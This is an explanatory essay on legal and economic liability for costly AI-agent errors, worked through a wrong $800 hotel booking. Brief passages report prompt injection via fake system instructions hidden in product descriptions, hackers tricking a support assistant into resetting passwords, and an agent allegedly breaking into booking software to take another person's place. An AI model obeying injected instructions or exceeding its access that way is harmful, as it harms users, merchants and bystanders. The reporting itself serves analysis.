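# Who Should Pay When an AI System Makes a Costly Mistake: Developers, Deployers, Merchants and Consumers

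## The parties, the kinds of loss and the legal rules

Law, contracts and payment rules together determine who bears the cost when an AI system makes a costly mistake. Lawyers call this the question of liability. Courts have long had rules for harm caused by careless drivers and by employees who give customers bad advice. Those rules are harder to apply to AI systems, because several companies usually contribute to one system and the system may take a step that none of them chose. They are harder still to apply to AI agents, which take actions such as buying, booking or changing files as well as producing text.

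Few courts have ruled on who is liable when an AI system makes a costly mistake. In a June 2026 guide to the legal frameworks for agentic AI, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit wrote that the question of who answers for an agent's acts "remains unsettled" in the United States. England and Wales have more detailed guidance. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues (July 2026), sets out how existing law treats AI harm that nobody caused on purpose. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group whose statements do not bind judges, though judges have often cited them.

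### One booking and the parties behind it

In an ordinary error, a consumer asks a travel company's AI agent for a refundable hotel room, but the agent books a non-refundable one for the wrong dates and charges the consumer's card $800. The hotel keeps the money because the rate allows no refund, and the consumer has no use for the room.

The developer is the company that trained the AI model inside the agent. The deployer is the travel company, which built the model into a booking service and offered that service to the public. The merchant is the hotel, which sold the room. The user is whoever gives the AI system its task. Here the user is a consumer, meaning a user acting for private purposes. The payment firms that handled the charge are the bank that issued the consumer's card, the card network, and the hotel's bank.

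One company can hold several of these roles. If the travel company had trained its own model, it would be both developer and deployer. Many travel sites also sell the room themselves and charge the card in their own name, which makes them the merchant too. The hotel might also use an AI agent to handle the booking, which would make the merchant a deployer and put AI systems on both sides of the sale. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords on Instagram accounts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta as both the system's provider and its deployer.

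The chain can also be longer than in the hotel example. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes chains in which several deployers adapt the same model, in sequence or in parallel, before it reaches any user. It also points out that the EU's AI Act calls the developer of an AI system its "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party that the paper calls the user. Anyone who moves between statutes and contracts therefore has to check how each one uses these terms.

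### Whose loss, and what kind

The $800 is the user's own financial loss, caused by an agent that was acting for the user and did the job badly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) calls this the "errant agent problem" and gives buying the wrong item, or the right one at an unacceptable price, as typical cases. The sums can be much larger. In an example from *Acting with AI* (2026), a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking slots at Davos, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. Businesses can lose money this way too. In a hypothetical from Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), a retailer's AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a best-selling product, which costs the retailer millions in lost sales.

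The situation is different when a customer relies on information from a business's AI. Suppose the hotel's website chatbot had told the consumer that the rate was refundable. The consumer would then have lost $800 by relying on the hotel's AI, without using an agent of their own. In a similar Canadian case described by Frankfurt Kurnit, an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a tribunal held the airline responsible.

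Bystanders are people who neither used the AI system nor had a contract with anyone in the chain. If the travel company's agent had broken into an unrelated company's server while looking for a cheaper rate and crashed it, that company would be a bystander. Axios reported a milder case in August 2026, in which an Australian asked an AI agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took somebody else's place. The person who lost the place had dealt with the gym, but never with the agent or its maker. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on incident records, which found that those harmed are often third parties, groups or society at large rather than the system's users.

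### Why tort law often ignores lost money

These distinctions matter because tort law, the body of law that makes people pay for wrongs outside any contract, usually doesn't compensate what lawyers call purely economic loss. This is a loss of money without injury to the person claiming or damage to their property. A pedestrian injured by a careless driver can recover lost wages, but a shop that loses a day's trade because the same crash closed the road usually recovers nothing. The $800 hotel room is also a purely economic loss.

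In English law, someone who carelessly causes such a loss is generally liable only if they have a "special relationship" with the person who suffers it. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* quotes that phrase from the taskforce's January 2026 draft. The relationship usually involves a contract. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, it depends on one party having assumed responsibility towards the other, and in practice the chain of contracts often matters most. Many American courts reach similar results under the economic loss rule, with exceptions that differ from state to state.

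Judges have two main reasons for the limit. The first is that financial harm spreads without a natural stopping point. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The second is that people who deal with each other can agree in advance who bears which risk, and tort law should not change what they agreed.

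Neither reason is very convincing for a single hotel booking. The victim and the amount are known, and a consumer who clicks through a travel company's terms has not bargained over anything. The first reason is stronger for a developer, whose faulty update could spoil bookings across thousands of services and expose it to the open-ended liability that worried Cardozo.

So contract and payment law decide who bears the loss from many AI errors. The consumer has a contract with the travel company and another with the bank that issued the card. Without suing, the consumer can ask the bank for a chargeback. This reverses the card payment and usually moves the loss from the bank to the merchant. *AI Agents and the Law* notes that a chargeback can often undo a purchase when the buyer believes the agent acted outside its authority. The consumer probably has no contract with the developer, so the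 developer is the hardest party to recover the $800 from.

Customers who rely on what a business's chatbot tells them have a stronger claim, because English law allows compensation for financial loss caused by false statements. A business that presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the taskforce's final statement. The firm's head of AI advisory was in the statement's expert group. Bystanders who suffer injury or property damage can use ordinary tort law. Those who lose only money are in the weakest position, because they have no contract to sue on and tort law mostly doesn't compensate purely financial loss.

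### The liability rules, applied to the hotel room

Contract liability makes a party pay for breaking a promise, often even if that party was not careless. According to Burges Salmon, the taskforce sees no special difficulty in applying contract liability to AI and expects it to be the main way that companies in a supply chain divide their losses. In the hotel example, the consumer would have to show that the travel company promised to book what the consumer asked for, and that no valid term in the company's conditions excludes the claim.

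A second contract question is whether the consumer owes the hotel anything at all. The answer depends on agency law, the rules about when one party's act binds another. Frankfurt Kurnit explain that a person is bound by what they actually authorised, by what a third party could reasonably believe they had authorised, and by an unauthorised deal whose benefits they knowingly accept. The consumer will argue that they authorised a refundable room on other dates, while the hotel will argue that it received a normal booking and had no way of knowing the agent had exceeded its authority. American law has no settled answer yet for consumers' AI agents.

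To succeed in negligence, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss. For the hotel room, the consumer would have to establish a duty that covers purely financial loss, and then show that a careful travel company would have taken a precaution this one did not, such as asking the consumer to confirm the dates and refund terms before paying. Burges Salmon's summary suggests that English courts would probably hold a careless user of AI liable, along with the developer of a narrowly targeted application, while the developer of a general-purpose model would mostly escape liability for uses it could not foresee.

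Under strict liability, the consumer would need to show only that the agent's booking caused the $800 loss. The travel company's excellent testing record would be no defence, because liability would not depend on how much care the company took. A legislature would almost certainly have to create such a rule. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law.

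Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, often without proof of carelessness. The consumer would have to show that the booking agent counts as a product, that it was defective, and that the law covers a purely financial loss. All three are doubtful in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software, Burges Salmon report, and the Law Commission plans to review the point. Even where the Act applies, it covers only death, injury and damage to private property, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, does treat software and AI systems as products, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But the directive compensates only injury, damaged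 property and lost or corrupted data, so it does not cover the hotel bill. It may not cover a stranger's crashed server either, since it protects private individuals and excludes property that they use only for work.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relation between them, as an employer pays for an employee. English law requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI system itself, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) also concludes from the final statement. The travel company's booking agent therefore cannot be treated as a junior employee for this purpose. In the hotel example, vicarious liability would require a human employee to have done something wrong, for instance by approving the booking without reading it.

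### The machine cannot pay

A legal person can own property, owe debts and appear in court. People and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. An AI agent "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it, so the duty to pay has to fall on somebody else. Giving the agent a funded account would change little, because the money in it belongs to whoever opened it.

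California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute leaves open which of those defendants should pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that no AI agent should be able to do significant business without a registration that ties it to a responsible legal person. Registration would help victims who cannot find out who is behind an agent, but it would do little for the consumer with the hotel room, who already knows which travel company was involved and needs to know whether it has to pay.

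### Who turns up in the incident records

Allmendinger and colleagues have the closest available data on how often each party is behind a real AI failure, though they collected it to study whether companies warn investors about the kinds of AI harm that later occur. They gathered 9,001 incidents, dated from January 2016 to September 2026, from three public databases. They kept the 1,901 in which a company that provided or deployed the system had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the incident.

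A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each incident's record and the linked articles and identified the parties under definitions close to the EU's. The deployer used the system under its own authority. The provider developed it and put it on the market or into service under its own name. An "upstream provider" supplied the component that failed, such as a model inside another company's product. Claude had to support each label with a quotation. On 100 incidents, it agreed closely with a human coder. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 across all labels. A second model recoded a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed well on providers, at 0.86 to 0.92, but less well on deployers, at 0.66 to 0.84, because deployers are harder to identify even from the articles.

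The paper gives no total for each role, so it doesn't show whether deployers, for example, account for most failures. Companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Those that only deployed it may have relied on general warnings about defective products, as Allmendinger and colleagues suggest. A warning to investors is also poor evidence of who could have prevented an error.

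Two coding rules matter to anyone reusing the data. First, a private person who uses an AI system does not count as a deployer. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, the coders therefore recorded Google as the provider and entered no deployer, although Google had built the model and run the service. Second, the main analysis excludes upstream providers. The travel company would probably appear as both provider and deployer of its booking agent, and the developer of the underlying model would not appear. Adding SEC-registered upstream providers made 53 more incidents eligible, but this count does not show how often a supplier's model was involved.

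The sample leans heavily towards famous companies, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounting for 76% of it. OpenAI is missing because it does not file with the SEC, though the full collection links it to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The databases depend on news coverage, so they will rarely include an $800 booking error, and they contain allegations as well as established facts. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use in the full collection, 1,706 have no company or other organisation recorded as the AI's provider or deployer.

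### The questions, in order

Somebody who has to allocate a loss therefore cannot read the answer off the records, or off the name of a legal rule. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whose proposal *Law at the Speed of AI* describes, would divide liability by each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to remedy it afterwards. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), likewise wants responsibility to sit with those best able to prevent harm, and complains that powerful developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. Prevention comes first in both accounts, and the means to pay can only be checked once there is a payer in view. That gives an order for the questions:

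1. Who could have prevented this error, and at what cost?
2. If everyone took reasonable care and the error happened anyway, what rule should govern the loss?
3. What is the case for charging each candidate: the deployer, the developer, the merchant and payment firms, or the user?
4. If several parties were at fault, how should they share the loss, and may the injured party collect all of it from any one of them (joint and several liability)?
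5. Do contracts or insurance move the loss to somebody else, and can whoever is left actually pay?

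## Working out who can prevent the error at least cost

Prevention comes first largely because of an argument by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he proposed that accident law should keep down the sum of the harm that accidents cause and what people spend to avoid them. A loss should therefore fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. If a travel company has to refund every wrong booking, it will add a date check as soon as the check costs less than the refunds it saves. Charging a party that could do nothing about the error would not prevent such errors.

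A low-cost precaution is of little use if the party who could take it doesn't know whether it is worth taking. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff therefore asked who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. A consumer can check an AI agent's booking before paying for it, but can't tell whether the agent goes wrong once in fifty bookings or once in five thousand, and so can't judge how carefully to check. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt counts such gaps in information among the familiar problems of delegating work, and doubts that monitoring will solve them when an AI agent works at superhuman speed and makes decisions that nobody can interpret.

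Courts judging negligence ask a narrower question, which is whether the defendant took enough care. The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L, meaning the precaution costs less than the expected loss it removes.

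Written like that, the formula treats a precaution as removing the whole risk. Most remove part of it, and somebody else may already have removed another part. What matters is the next unit of care. If c(x) is the cost of taking x units of care and p(x) is the chance that a booking still fails, the aim is to make c(x) + p(x) × L as small as possible. One more unit is worth taking as long as:

extra cost of that unit < fall in p(x) × L

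A second date check might cost as much as the first and catch almost no errors that the first missed. Due care would then require only the first check, even though each costs far less than an $800 room.

### The arithmetic for one hotel booking

In an invented example where several parties could act, 2% of bookings for the $800 room fail when nobody takes precautions, and each failure wastes the full price, so the expected loss is $16 a booking. Extra training by the developer costs $0.20 a booking and halves the errors. An automatic date check by the travel company costs $0.50 a booking and halves the remaining errors. Review by the consumer takes $1.50 worth of time and is assumed to catch 80% of the errors that are left, though the real rate may differ. The hotel can remove the whole loss by offering free cancellation, but this costs it $5 a booking in empty rooms.

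| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss left | Total per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Deployer only | $0.50 | $8.00 | $8.50 |
| Developer only | $0.20 | $8.00 | $8.20 |
| All four | $7.20 | $0.00 | $7.20 |
| Hotel only | $5.00 | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| Consumer only | $1.50 | $3.20 | $4.70 |
| Developer and deployer | $0.70 | $4.00 | $4.70 |
| Deployer and consumer | $2.00 | $1.60 | $3.60 |
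| Developer and consumer | $1.70 | $1.60 | $3.30 |
| Developer, deployer and consumer | $2.20 | $0.80 | $3.00 |

The cheapest plan uses the training, the date check and the review. It costs $3.00 in all, with $2.20 spent on these precautions and $0.80 in residual loss. Each precaution passes the Hand test even with the other two in place: the training saves $0.80 for $0.20, the date check saves $0.80 for $0.50, and the review saves $3.20 for $1.50. Free cancellation would cost $5 to save the last $0.80, so the hotel isn't careless if it refuses to offer it. Who should bear that residual loss is a separate question.

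Looking for a single least-cost avoider gives the wrong answer in this example. The developer's precaution is by far the cheapest, and the consumer achieves the most alone, but every plan that relies on one party costs at least $4.70.

The parties also need a reason to act. Suppose the consumer bears every loss and the two companies don't expect to lose business over it. The consumer will review the bookings, the companies will save their money, and the total will be $4.70. If the travel company has to refund every failed booking instead, it will run the date check and has good reason to pay the developer for better training, but the consumer gains nothing by spending $1.50 of time on a review. The total is again $4.70, and it can fall to $3.00 only if all three parties stand to lose something when a booking fails.

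Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, find a related problem in a formal model of a user, the company that provides the user's AI agent, and the platform where the user has an account. Each invests before they bargain over the gains. If users have an unconditional right to let an agent operate their accounts, the provider invests too little in safety, because part of the harm falls on the platform and on strangers. If the platform can shut agents out at will, the user and the provider invest too little in making the agent work. Zhang and Xu would protect access only for agents that meet verifiable standards.

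*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that AI developers are the least-cost avoiders, rather than users or operators. The paper is about the most advanced models and doesn't argue the point itself. When an agent books the wrong hotel date, the least-cost avoider depends on figures like those in the table. Other kinds of loss can have a different least-cost avoider. If the agent crashes a stranger's server, neither the consumer's review of the booking nor the hotel's cancellation terms would have helped. The candidates are then the developer, the travel company and, if the server was badly secured, its owner.

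### Tracing an error to its source

None of these sums can start until somebody knows where the error began. For the hotel booking there are four possible places.

| Where the error began | What points to it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The request and the page were clear, but the agent still chose wrongly, and other models do better with the same material | Exact model version, everything the model received, every step it took |
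| The deployer's set-up | The same model books correctly with different instructions, tools or checks | The deployer's instructions and settings, tool results, a history of changes |
| The merchant's page | The price or refund terms were missing, contradictory or false | A dated copy of the page as the agent saw it, the hotel's confirmation |
| The user's instruction | The request left out or misstated the dates or the refund condition | The user's exact words and any later approval |

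An investigator can separate these causes by replaying the booking and changing one thing at a time. Because an AI agent may behave differently on identical inputs, the investigator needs to measure the failure rate over many runs rather than rely on one replay. Two causes often occur together, such as a vague request and an agent that failed to ask about it.

Tracing an agent's failure to its cause by hand is slow. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a run may contain dozens or even hundreds of steps, with a single early decision behind the failure, and describes manual tracing as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. *FALAT* (2026) presents a program that separates steps that introduce an error from steps that inherit it, then tests whether correcting a suspect step would have rescued the task. At its best, the program found the decisive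 step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of harder, hand-crafted ones. That is useful to an engineer looking for bugs but far too unreliable to settle on its own who owes $800. A liability decision requires less detail, though, because it is enough to know whose part of the system failed.

It is also unsafe to assume that the model caused the error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems, in which poor system design and coordination failures did as much harm as errors by individual models.

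Merchants' websites also cause problems. In September 2026, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues took a specific purchase request, with a fixed budget and a refund or cancellation condition, to each of four large merchants (*Get In, Decide, Prove*, 2026). They checked whether each merchant's own pages settled seven points, and none settled all seven. One hotel didn't give its cancellation terms until the reservation confirmation, so an agent looking for a refundable room could not have known whether it was booking one. The four-merchant result is tentative because a single AI rater judged the sites from one observation each. But when the researchers applied fixed rules to 330 online stores, they could determine the full price at only 18, partly because many sites don't let automated visitors read enough of their pages.

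In the same pilot, a resort's page gave a nightly rate but did not mention tax, so the agent could not tell whether the stay fitted the budget. The cancellation rule was exact, and the agent declined because the rule did not meet the buyer's condition. The case suggests that deployers can take a low-cost precaution by setting their agents to stop whenever the price or the refund terms remain unclear.

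The records in the table differ in what they can prove, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues also explain. An agent's log shows only what the agent reported seeing. An offer signed by the merchant commits the merchant to its terms, and an independent capture of the page can show what it displayed. The payment processor's record establishes the amount, the merchant and the time of payment, but contains nothing about refunds. At all four merchants, the agent's log was the only evidence of the terms at the moment of decision.

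Even a complete trace ends at a step taken by software, which someone must then connect to a human choice. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts draw a graph of the links between developers, fine-tuners (companies that adapt a trained model), deployers and users, and treat the system's safety features as evidence of how much care those people took. This graph needs records from every company in the chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends an auditable trail from the source data to the final action, with one entry for each handoff between agents.

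### What experiments on shopping agents show

Researchers have started letting AI agents shop in artificial markets to measure how much each party's choices matter. The experiments show who can change the error rate but not what the change would cost, so they can't by themselves identify who can prevent the error at least cost.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), by a team based partly at Columbia and Yale, tested AI agents in a mock online store. Each agent saw eight products in two rows of four and chose one. Some tests had exactly one right answer, such as when the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the price difference was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheapest product in 63.7% of trials, Sonnet 3.7 in 21.0% and Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed it in 25.8% and GPT-4.1 in 9.3%. Developers have since released much stronger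 models, so these rates are out of date, but they show how much a developer can change the error rate from one version to the next when the shop and the instructions stay the same.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a mostly Microsoft team, put agents on both sides of the market. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers bought from agents for 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that missed any of these counted as worthless, and the customer's gain was the purchase's value minus the price paid.

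The search system strongly affected how well the agents did. When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with an ordinary text search, and worse still when it returned longer lists. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Whoever runs the search, which may be the deployer or a separate marketplace, decides how long the list is.

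All the models also tended to take the first offer that arrived, doing so between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. A deployer could block payment until the agent has received several offers, though the experiment did not test this.

A deployer can often also control how much reasoning the model does before it acts. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the test of longer lists, and Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, so their agents may look worse than they had to be. Wadi and Ma (2026) varied reasoning effort across 7,000 sessions with five models and found that a product's position on the page affected the final choice mainly when effort was low. More reasoning adds expense and delay to every purchase, so it is the sort of precaution to which the Hand formula applies.

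Deployers can also fix some errors without changing the model. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that kept pressing "Buy Now" on a page where the button did not work, until it ran out of steps. Stored notes on how such pages work and how to return to the main product page solved the problem. But of 62 runs that still failed, half ended with the agent choosing the right kind of product in the wrong size, colour or quantity, much like booking the right hotel for the wrong dates.

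Studies differ on how advertising affects shopping agents. In the mock store, a "sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, lowering a 10% chance to about 8% or 9%. But Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports a Princeton and University of Washington study of flight booking in which 15 of 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored option more than half the time. That study set the user's interests against the platform's, which probably explains the difference. If so, much depends on the deployer, who decides whether its agent is set up to favour a sponsor.

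Merchants influence purchases through their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. A single rewrite raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, although most individual products saw no significant change. Persuasive wording of this kind is not an error by anyone. But some businesses in the Microsoft market hid fake system instructions in their descriptions. They often received all the payments from GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected. The merchant is plainly the wrongdoer in that case, but whoever chose the buying model determined whether the instructions would work.

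Users can influence an agent by stating what they want, but instructions do little to remove its biases. In the mock store, telling the agent to ignore a product's position barely reduced the effect of position. Also telling it to put price first made it much more sensitive to price.

Models differ widely in how they handle a user who says too little. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) gave eight agents 100 shopping tasks each, and they failed to ask a needed question at rates from 2.9% to 33.6%. Every model tested in *CARTBench* (2026) sometimes treated an unknown preference as settled. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examined 69 failed runs by GPT-5 and found similar faults, including claims about the user's preferences that the agent had never checked against its stored record. A consumer who forgets to mention refunds has been careless,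 but a question from the agent would take only a few seconds. The developer can train the model to ask it, and the travel company can refuse to take payment until the agent has an answer.

### Hindsight, missing logs and new models

With the other three precautions in place, only one booking in 1,000 still fails, so at $5 per booking the hotel would spend $5,000 on free cancellation to save $800. People find it hard to reason this way after the loss, when $5 looks like a bargain. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, reported in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), three-quarters of the people who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify a precaution, but a majority of those who judged after learning that a flood had happened thought it negligent not to have taken the precaution.

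Replaying an AI error can strengthen this bias, because an investigator who tries enough changes will nearly always find one that would have saved the booking. A fairer test is to apply the change to every booking the company handled, including the good ones it would have delayed or blocked. The test should also use the failure rates the company knew or could have known beforehand.

Missing logs cause a different kind of mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) re-examined 184 failures in a standard test collection, which records what each agent produced but not what it received. In at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably tell which part of the system was responsible. A consumer with an $800 hotel bill usually has much less evidence, perhaps only a confirmation email. The travel company holds most of the records, so if the consumer has to prove where the error began, the company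 benefits from keeping fewer of them. A legislator or contract drafter can remove that advantage by counting missing logs against the party that should have kept them. For very small purchases, though, keeping logs may cost more than it saves.

The figures also go out of date, and new models are not better at everything. In the mock store, when one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed to choose it in 6.7% of trials, and its successor, Sonnet 4, in 28.7%. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row of products to the top row. A deployer that had adjusted its service to the old behaviour would have had to redo that work through no fault of its own.

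A more reliable model can change who should take precautions. Suppose a new model halves the basic failure rate in the hotel example, from 2% to 1%, and every precaution costs the same and works as well as before. With the training and the consumer's review in place, the date check now saves $0.40 and costs $0.50, so the travel company should drop it. If the rate halves again, to 0.5%, the cheapest plan is the training plus the date check, and the consumer's review is no longer worth the time. A statute or card-network rule that requires consumers to confirm every booking could therefore be right when it is written but wasteful two models later. A rule that requires whatever precautions were worth their cost on the day of the booking will last longer, but a judge who applies it may have to work out the failure rate of a model its developer has withdrawn.

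## Deciding who pays when nobody was careless

Even the cheapest plan for the hotel booking leaves an average loss of $0.80 per booking. Over a million bookings, 1,000 people each pay $800 for a room they can't use. Everyone took the care that the Hand formula requires, so we can't decide who should pay by asking who was at fault.

When nobody was careless, a negligence rule leaves the loss with whoever suffers it, while strict liability moves it to a business. Economists have compared the two rules for about half a century. They find that the choice has little effect on how carefully people act, at least when courts judge care accurately, but a larger effect on how much people use a risky product and how much its maker spends on research to make it safer.

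### Care under the two rules

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell gives the argument about care in a survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Let x now be what a business spends on care, with p(x) still the chance of a loss and L its size. Under strict liability, the business pays for its care and for every accident, so it chooses the x that minimizes x + p(x) × L, which is also the best choice for society. Under negligence, it pays for accidents only if its care falls below the court's standard. If the court sets the standard at this same level, the business will meet it, because it then pays only for care.

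The travel company's date check shows how this works. With the developer's training and the consumer's review already in place, the company faces these expected costs per booking:

| Rule | Without the date check | With the date check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1.60 | $1.30 |
| Negligence | $1.60 | $0.50 |

The company runs the check under either rule. The $0.80 difference in the last column is the residual loss, which the company bears under strict liability and the consumer bears under negligence.

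Strict liability alone would remove the consumer's reason to review the booking. Lawmakers can add a defence of contributory negligence, so that a consumer who skips a reasonable review gets no compensation. Skipping the review would then cost the consumer $4.00 in expected losses. If the law also sets a standard for how the developer trains the AI system, either rule can produce the $3.00 plan.

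This assumes that courts get the standard of care right. Shavell points out that a court applying negligence must determine the best level of care and observe the actual level, while under strict liability it needs to observe only the harm. The defence brings back part of the problem, since the court must then judge the consumer's care. A business that fears a court may misjudge its care will often take too much care, perhaps by adding a second date check that catches almost no errors.

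Legal costs matter too. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Strict liability probably produces more claims, but each negligence claim costs more because the parties argue over whether the defendant was careful. Few people with an $800 room at stake would pay an expert to examine a travel company's testing, so a negligence rule may leave the consumer with nothing even when the company was careless.

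### How much people use the system

Shavell's best-known result is about activity levels, meaning how often people do the risky thing. If a business uses its system w times and gets a benefit of b(w), the best w makes b(w) − w × (x + p(x) × L) as large as possible. The last use should therefore be worth at least x + p(x) × L. Under negligence, a careful business pays only x each time, so it keeps using the system until the last use is worth only x. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of careful drivers who go out on a whim because they won't have to pay for the pedestrians they hit. A court could in theory treat too much driving as careless, but it would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive.

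AI agents make overuse very cheap. An agent that checks room rates every minute for a week costs its user little, but it visits other companies' servers thousands of times, and each visit adds to the risk of crashing one. If the travel company has taken due care, negligence law gives neither the company nor its customers a reason to cut back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that this sort of problem will grow. It argues that computing power keeps lowering the cost of having an agent do a task, while checking the work depends on scarce human time, so firms profit from deploying agents that nobody has checked and other people bear part of the risk.

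The consumer with the hotel room is the travel company's customer, whereas the owner of a crashed server is a stranger to it. Under negligence, customers bear the residual loss, so they can consider it when deciding whether to use the agent, but only if they know how large it is. A consumer who thinks the agent fails once in 5,000 bookings will allow for a loss of $0.16 per booking instead of the actual $0.80, and will use it for some bookings that would be better made by hand. Under strict liability, the price already includes the $0.80, so the consumer's guess doesn't matter.

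Shavell analyzes the possible rules for services that customers buy one at a time. In this table, a rule succeeds if sellers and customers take the right care and customers buy the right amount.

| What customers know | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller's risk | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The average risk only | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
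| Not even the average risk | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

The bottom row is probably the realistic one for AI agents, because failure rates change with every new model. Things that customers buy once and then use as often as they like are an exception. Shavell's example is a power lawnmower, whose owner has no reason to mow less often if the maker pays for every accident. An agent that charges for each booking is like a restaurant meal, while an agent on a flat monthly subscription is more like the lawnmower.

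Between strangers, strict liability also has a weakness, because a server owner who is sure of compensation has no reason to limit how much they put online. No rule based on care alone can make both sides choose the right amount of activity, since that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Shavell therefore prefers strict liability where limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. He thinks this helps explain why the law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities and to wild animals, whose victims are usually doing ordinary things. An agent that roams other companies' systems fits this description fairly well, since running a website is an ordinary activity.

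Courts generally also require an activity to be uncommon for strict liability to apply. Shavell (2018) rejects this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. The restriction would be awkward for AI agents, because they would become less likely to qualify for strict liability as more people used them and the total harm grew.

### Making the developer pay for what is left

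Negligence gives no incentive to do anything that courts leave out of the standard of care. Shavell's two examples are avoiding overuse and researching safety.

In the hotel example, suppose the developer could halve the residual loss by spending another $0.30 a booking on research, which would remove some of the errors that get past the training, the date check and the review. The total would fall from $3.00 to $2.90, made up of $2.50 in precautions and research and $0.40 in residual loss. If the developer bears none of that loss, it spends $0.30 and saves nothing. It might still do the research to attract customers, but only if they can tell that its model has become safer.

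Under the Hand formula, a developer is careless if it won't spend $0.30 to save $0.40. But to prove carelessness, the consumer would have to show that research nobody did would have succeeded, and how much it would have cost. Developers know far more about both than courts do.

Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi have proposed a rule called manufacturer residual liability for machines that make decisions, such as self-driving cars. Under this rule, as Parisi explains in *Liability or No Liability* (2023), careless operators and victims bear the losses they cause, and the manufacturer pays for all other accidents, even if its product has no defect. Ordinary product liability, including the EU's, requires a defect.

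| | Operator was careful | Operator was careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim was careful** | Manufacturer pays | Operator pays |
| **Victim was careless** | Victim bears the loss | Operator, victim or both, depending on the negligence rule in force |

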